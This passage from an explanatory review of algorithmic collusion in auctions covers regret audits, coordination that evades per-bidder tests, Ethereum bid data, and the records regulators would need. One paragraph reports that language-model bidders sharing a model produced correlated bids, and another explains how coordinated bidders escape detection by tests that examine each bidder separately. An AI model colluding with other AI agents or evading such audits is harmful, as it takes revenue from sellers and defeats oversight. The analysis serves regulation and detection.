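Failing the audit does not prove collusion. Hartline notes that sellers with bad algorithms fail it, as do sellers whose algorithms have learned strategies like tit-for-tat. The original proposal's justification is that good algorithms are readily available, so requiring them is reasonable. In an auction, though, regret can also come from bidding too much. If an auditor used the pre-switch bids as values, many of the bidders that Alcobendas and Zeithammer studied would probably fail the audit because they overpaid the seller.

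How much a passed regret test proves depends on the kind of regret. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that sellers with no ordinary regret can sustain arbitrarily high prices in a standard pricing model with two firms, while sellers with no swap regret meet the paper's condition for not colluding. If every bidder in a first-price auction has a fixed, known value and no swap regret, the theorems described earlier guarantee revenue close to the second-highest value. One bidder passing the test does not guarantee this, because a rival that fails could still push prices away from the competitive level.

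*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes coordinated bidders who each bid at every level exactly as often as a competitive bidder would, but who bid high or low at the same time. If two bids are each evenly spread between 0 and 1, the higher one averages 2/3 when they are independent and 1/2 when they always match, so the seller loses a quarter of its revenue. A test that examines each bidder's bids separately and wrongly flags 5% of competitive bidders will also flag 5% of the coordinated ones, however much data it has.

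These bidders do have swap regret, because each could profit from knowing when its rival bids low. Xu and colleagues argue that they would still pass, since competitive bidders whose bids contain unexplained noise also have regret. In their simulations, coordination never raised regret above that level, but they leave the general claim as a conjecture. The claim applies only if the noise consists of real departures from the best bid. If the unexplained variation comes from private values instead, the argument does not hold as it stands.

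Bidders that use the same language model could coordinate without an agreement. Xu and colleagues had 20 models bid in simulated first-price auctions, each under three different prompts. After they controlled for the features of each item, bids from the same model had a small but real correlation of 0.053, compared with 0.0001 for bids from different models.

In simulations, comparing bidders with one another always exposed strong coordination given enough data, but detecting it in real markets is harder. The researchers examined 77,684 bids by 39 bidders over 24 days in the auctions where specialised firms compete to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Bids there moved together so much that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have to ignore correlations below 0.50–0.81, depending on how the data were cleaned. Five bidders coordinating at that level could take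 4.6–10.6% of the seller's revenue undetected. Bids move together partly because some firms lawfully bid under several names, and Xu and colleagues traced 40 bidding identities to 23 operators. They suggest that regulators count independent decision-makers instead of trying to detect conspiracies.

Regulators could also forbid algorithms from exchanging information, as recent laws in California and New York are partly meant to do. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* argues that this would backfire. It proves that in some games, learners with no swap regret inevitably produce patterns of play that carry useful information about each other, so a complete ban would exclude algorithms that compete well. The theorem does not show that first-price auctions are among these games, and in some first-price auctions learners settle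 on a Nash equilibrium, where no such information remains.

### What data would answer the question?

Each alternative to collusion calls for different records, and different parties hold them.

| Question | Records needed | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Are the bids low, or are the values low? | The value estimate behind each bid, logged before the auction | Bidding firms |
| Do the bidders maximise profit or ROI? | The objective and targets set in the software | Bidding firms and advertisers |
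| Are budgets holding the bids down? | Budgets, spending schedules and the times when budgets ran out | Bidding firms, or the exchange if it runs the pacing |
| Would a higher bid have earned more? | All rival bids, reserve prices and unsold items | The exchange |
| Do rivals punish higher bids? | Working copies of the programs, or a record of responses to higher bids | Bidding firms and the exchange |
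| Are the bidders independent? | Who operates each bidding identity and who supplies its software | Bidding firms and their suppliers |

The exchange knows the most about competition but almost nothing about bidders' values. A single bidder knows its own values but little about the competition, although it can audit its own bidding if the exchange reports the lowest bid that would have won. Only a competition authority with legal powers could combine both sets of records. It would have to demand values logged at the time of bidding, because a bidder under investigation has an incentive to understate them.

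An exchange could learn about bidders' values by running a small, announced share of its auctions under the second-price rule. Profit and ROI maximisers would bid their values there, though bidders with budgets would not. Comparing these bids with first-price bids would take time. Alcobendas and Zeithammer found that bidders had not adjusted after three months, and warn against relying on short trials of a new payment rule.

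Researchers can also compare prices before and after firms adopt algorithms. Hartline and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, where prices rose substantially in markets with two competitors after both switched from manual to algorithmic pricing. The same comparison would be harder to interpret in advertising auctions, because bidders who had been paying too much would lower their bids after adopting better software. The seller would then lose revenue even if the new bids were competitive.

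*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* attributes the scarcity of field data on algorithmic auctions to most auctions being proprietary. The researchers in the Xandr study, for example, had records covering hundreds of millions of auctions a day but no individual bids, so they could measure how prices changed but could only infer why.
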